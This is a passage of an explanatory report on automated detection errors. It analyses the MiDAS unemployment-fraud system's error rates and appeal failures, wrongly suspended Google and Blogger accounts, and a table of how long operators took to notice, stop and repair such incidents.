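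In *Attempted takedown of a #MeToo archive fails*, the journalist Balter describes how Google took down his blog, with some 15 years of posts, under the same malware policy. According to Google's email, appeals usually took up to 10 business days, and the appeal form had no space to explain why the decision was wrong. Google restored the blog after 24 hours. Balter suspected a false complaint, but he could not have learned from the email if the real cause was a bug.

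Google said the bug had wrongly flagged sites "for less than a day" and that it was working on a fix. It did not say how many blogs it restored without an appeal. A company that knows its detector was at fault does not need to wait for appeals, because its records should show which sites it locked.

### Michigan's MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency took years to make that kind of correction. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had gotten benefits by fraud, often without an employee checking the findings. It then demanded the money back with penalties and interest, and seized wages and tax refunds.

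MiDAS appears to have applied fixed rules to benefit and wage records. It often accused people without all the information it needed because of a major fault in importing data, according to documents obtained by the Detroit Free Press and reported in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The 93% in that title is accurate but covers only some of the cases. It comes from a first review in 2016, in which the agency re-examined 22,427 findings and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer alone had decided these cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The full review found a lower rate, according to State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

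| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The last row is based on the total of 43,928 reversals reported in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by SBAM, a small-business association. If the full review kept the first review's results, about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. The first batch therefore had a higher error rate than the rest, and 85% is the better estimate for MiDAS acting alone.

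These percentages are shares of flags, not false-positive rates, so precision was about 15% for the computer alone. It was 56% when an investigator was involved, which is much higher but still very poor for an accusation of fraud. The agency may have sent investigators a different mix of cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review.

The state added that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The detector had often flagged a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. This distinction affects the refunds, because the agency could properly reclaim an overpayment but had no grounds for a fraud penalty.

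### Notice, appeal and the burden of proof

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes what happened to two of the people who sued. One of them, Teddy Broe, collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled him ineligible, and it later assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. It sent its messages to his online benefits account, which he had stopped using because he no longer received benefits. He appealed in writing in April 2015. The agency seized his tax refunds in May and at first rejected the appeal as too late, but it ruled in his favour in November, almost 16 months after the original decision.

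Grant Bauserman did appeal on time, through the agency's website, after it told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. The agency forwarded the case to the state's hearing system, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway, and in September it declared its own findings "null and void". Both men got their money back.

Broe had no effective notice, and Bauserman could appeal, but appealing did not suspend the penalty. Their experience was probably common. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In the official review, 4,955 cases were resolved through appeals and 62,784 were never appealed. All 43,928 wrong findings were among the cases never appealed,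 so correcting only the findings people challenged would have left them all in place.

The arithmetic explains why appeals leave so much uncorrected. If 60% of wrongly accused people see the notice, 30% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed, the share corrected is

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 14%

Better forms and faster hearings raise these numbers, but they can't match a bulk reversal, which also reaches people who never knew about the decision.

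The burden of proof determines what happens to people who don't contest a penalty. In practice, a MiDAS fraud finding stood unless the claimant disproved it. Similarly, Blogger could delete a blog if its owner did nothing. In the Exchange incident, Microsoft released the mail without waiting for each recipient to ask. An operator can protect people who don't respond by letting a penalty lapse unless an employee confirms it using evidence other than the detector's flag. Some fraudsters would then escape by doing nothing. Letting the penalty lapse for a suspected malware site would endanger visitors, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the site offline but not delete it until someone has reviewed it.

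Appeals remain useful for isolated mistakes that no bulk search would find. In November 2026, Google wrongly suspended the account of Noah Dunnagan, a software developer, after its systems misread signs of possible hijacking or abuse. Google restored the account after his complaint spread widely on social media, and users complained that the ordinary appeal process was largely automated and unclear, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Google said it would let many more people unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message, and that it doesn't delete the contents of a temporarily locked account (Playtech's *Google i-a blocat contul din greșeală*). A code makes sense for this kind of error because the owner usually still has the phone, but it would not have helped someone accused of benefit fraud, where the dispute is about what the person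 did.

In Michigan, the courts provided the last remedy. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the group lawsuit to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded those who had lost money earlier, even if the finding against them was wrong (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). In July 2022 the court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages. The state settled for $20 million, covering about 3,000 people, and a judge approved the agreement in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Judges on the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) were still divided over another claimant, Lillian Scott, who argued that her notices had been inadequate and that she should be allowed a late appeal.

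### How long each incident took

The times below run from the first wrong action, except for Microsoft in 2021, where they run from the company's first public message, and Cisco, where they run from the first known customer report. Where the only evidence of noticing is a public statement, the error may have been noticed sooner. "Repair" means the operator had reversed its past actions or restored normal service. In the DigiCert case, one update both stopped the error and repaired it, according to Aviatrix (2026), a security vendor. CrowdStrike's update caused crashes, not wrong verdicts. Blank cells mark unknown values.

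| Incident | Time to notice | Time to stop | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, from October 2013 | | About 22 months | Nearly 4 years to the end of the review, over 10 years to the settlement |
| Webroot, April 2017 | 13 minutes or less | 13 minutes | 2 days to a repair tool, longer for some customers |
| Microsoft, blocked domains, May 2021 | | About 1 hour | About 5½ hours |
| Cisco, wscript.exe, January 2024 | 10 hours or less | | |
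| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | | 78 minutes | |
| Microsoft, Gmail messages, April 2025 | | | More than 5 days |
| Microsoft, links within links, September 2025 | Less than a day | | More than 3 days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 minutes | About 3 hours | About 5½ hours |
| Microsoft, EX1227432, February 2026 | 15 hours or less | About 7 days | 7 days 14 hours |
| Microsoft, DigiCert certificates, April 2026 | | About 2 days, apparently | Same update as the stop |
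| OpenAI, Codex reviewer, July 2026 | | 4 days or less | |
| Google, Blogger, August 2026 | | Less than a day, according to Google | |
| Microsoft, Google search links, September 2026 | | About 7½ hours | |
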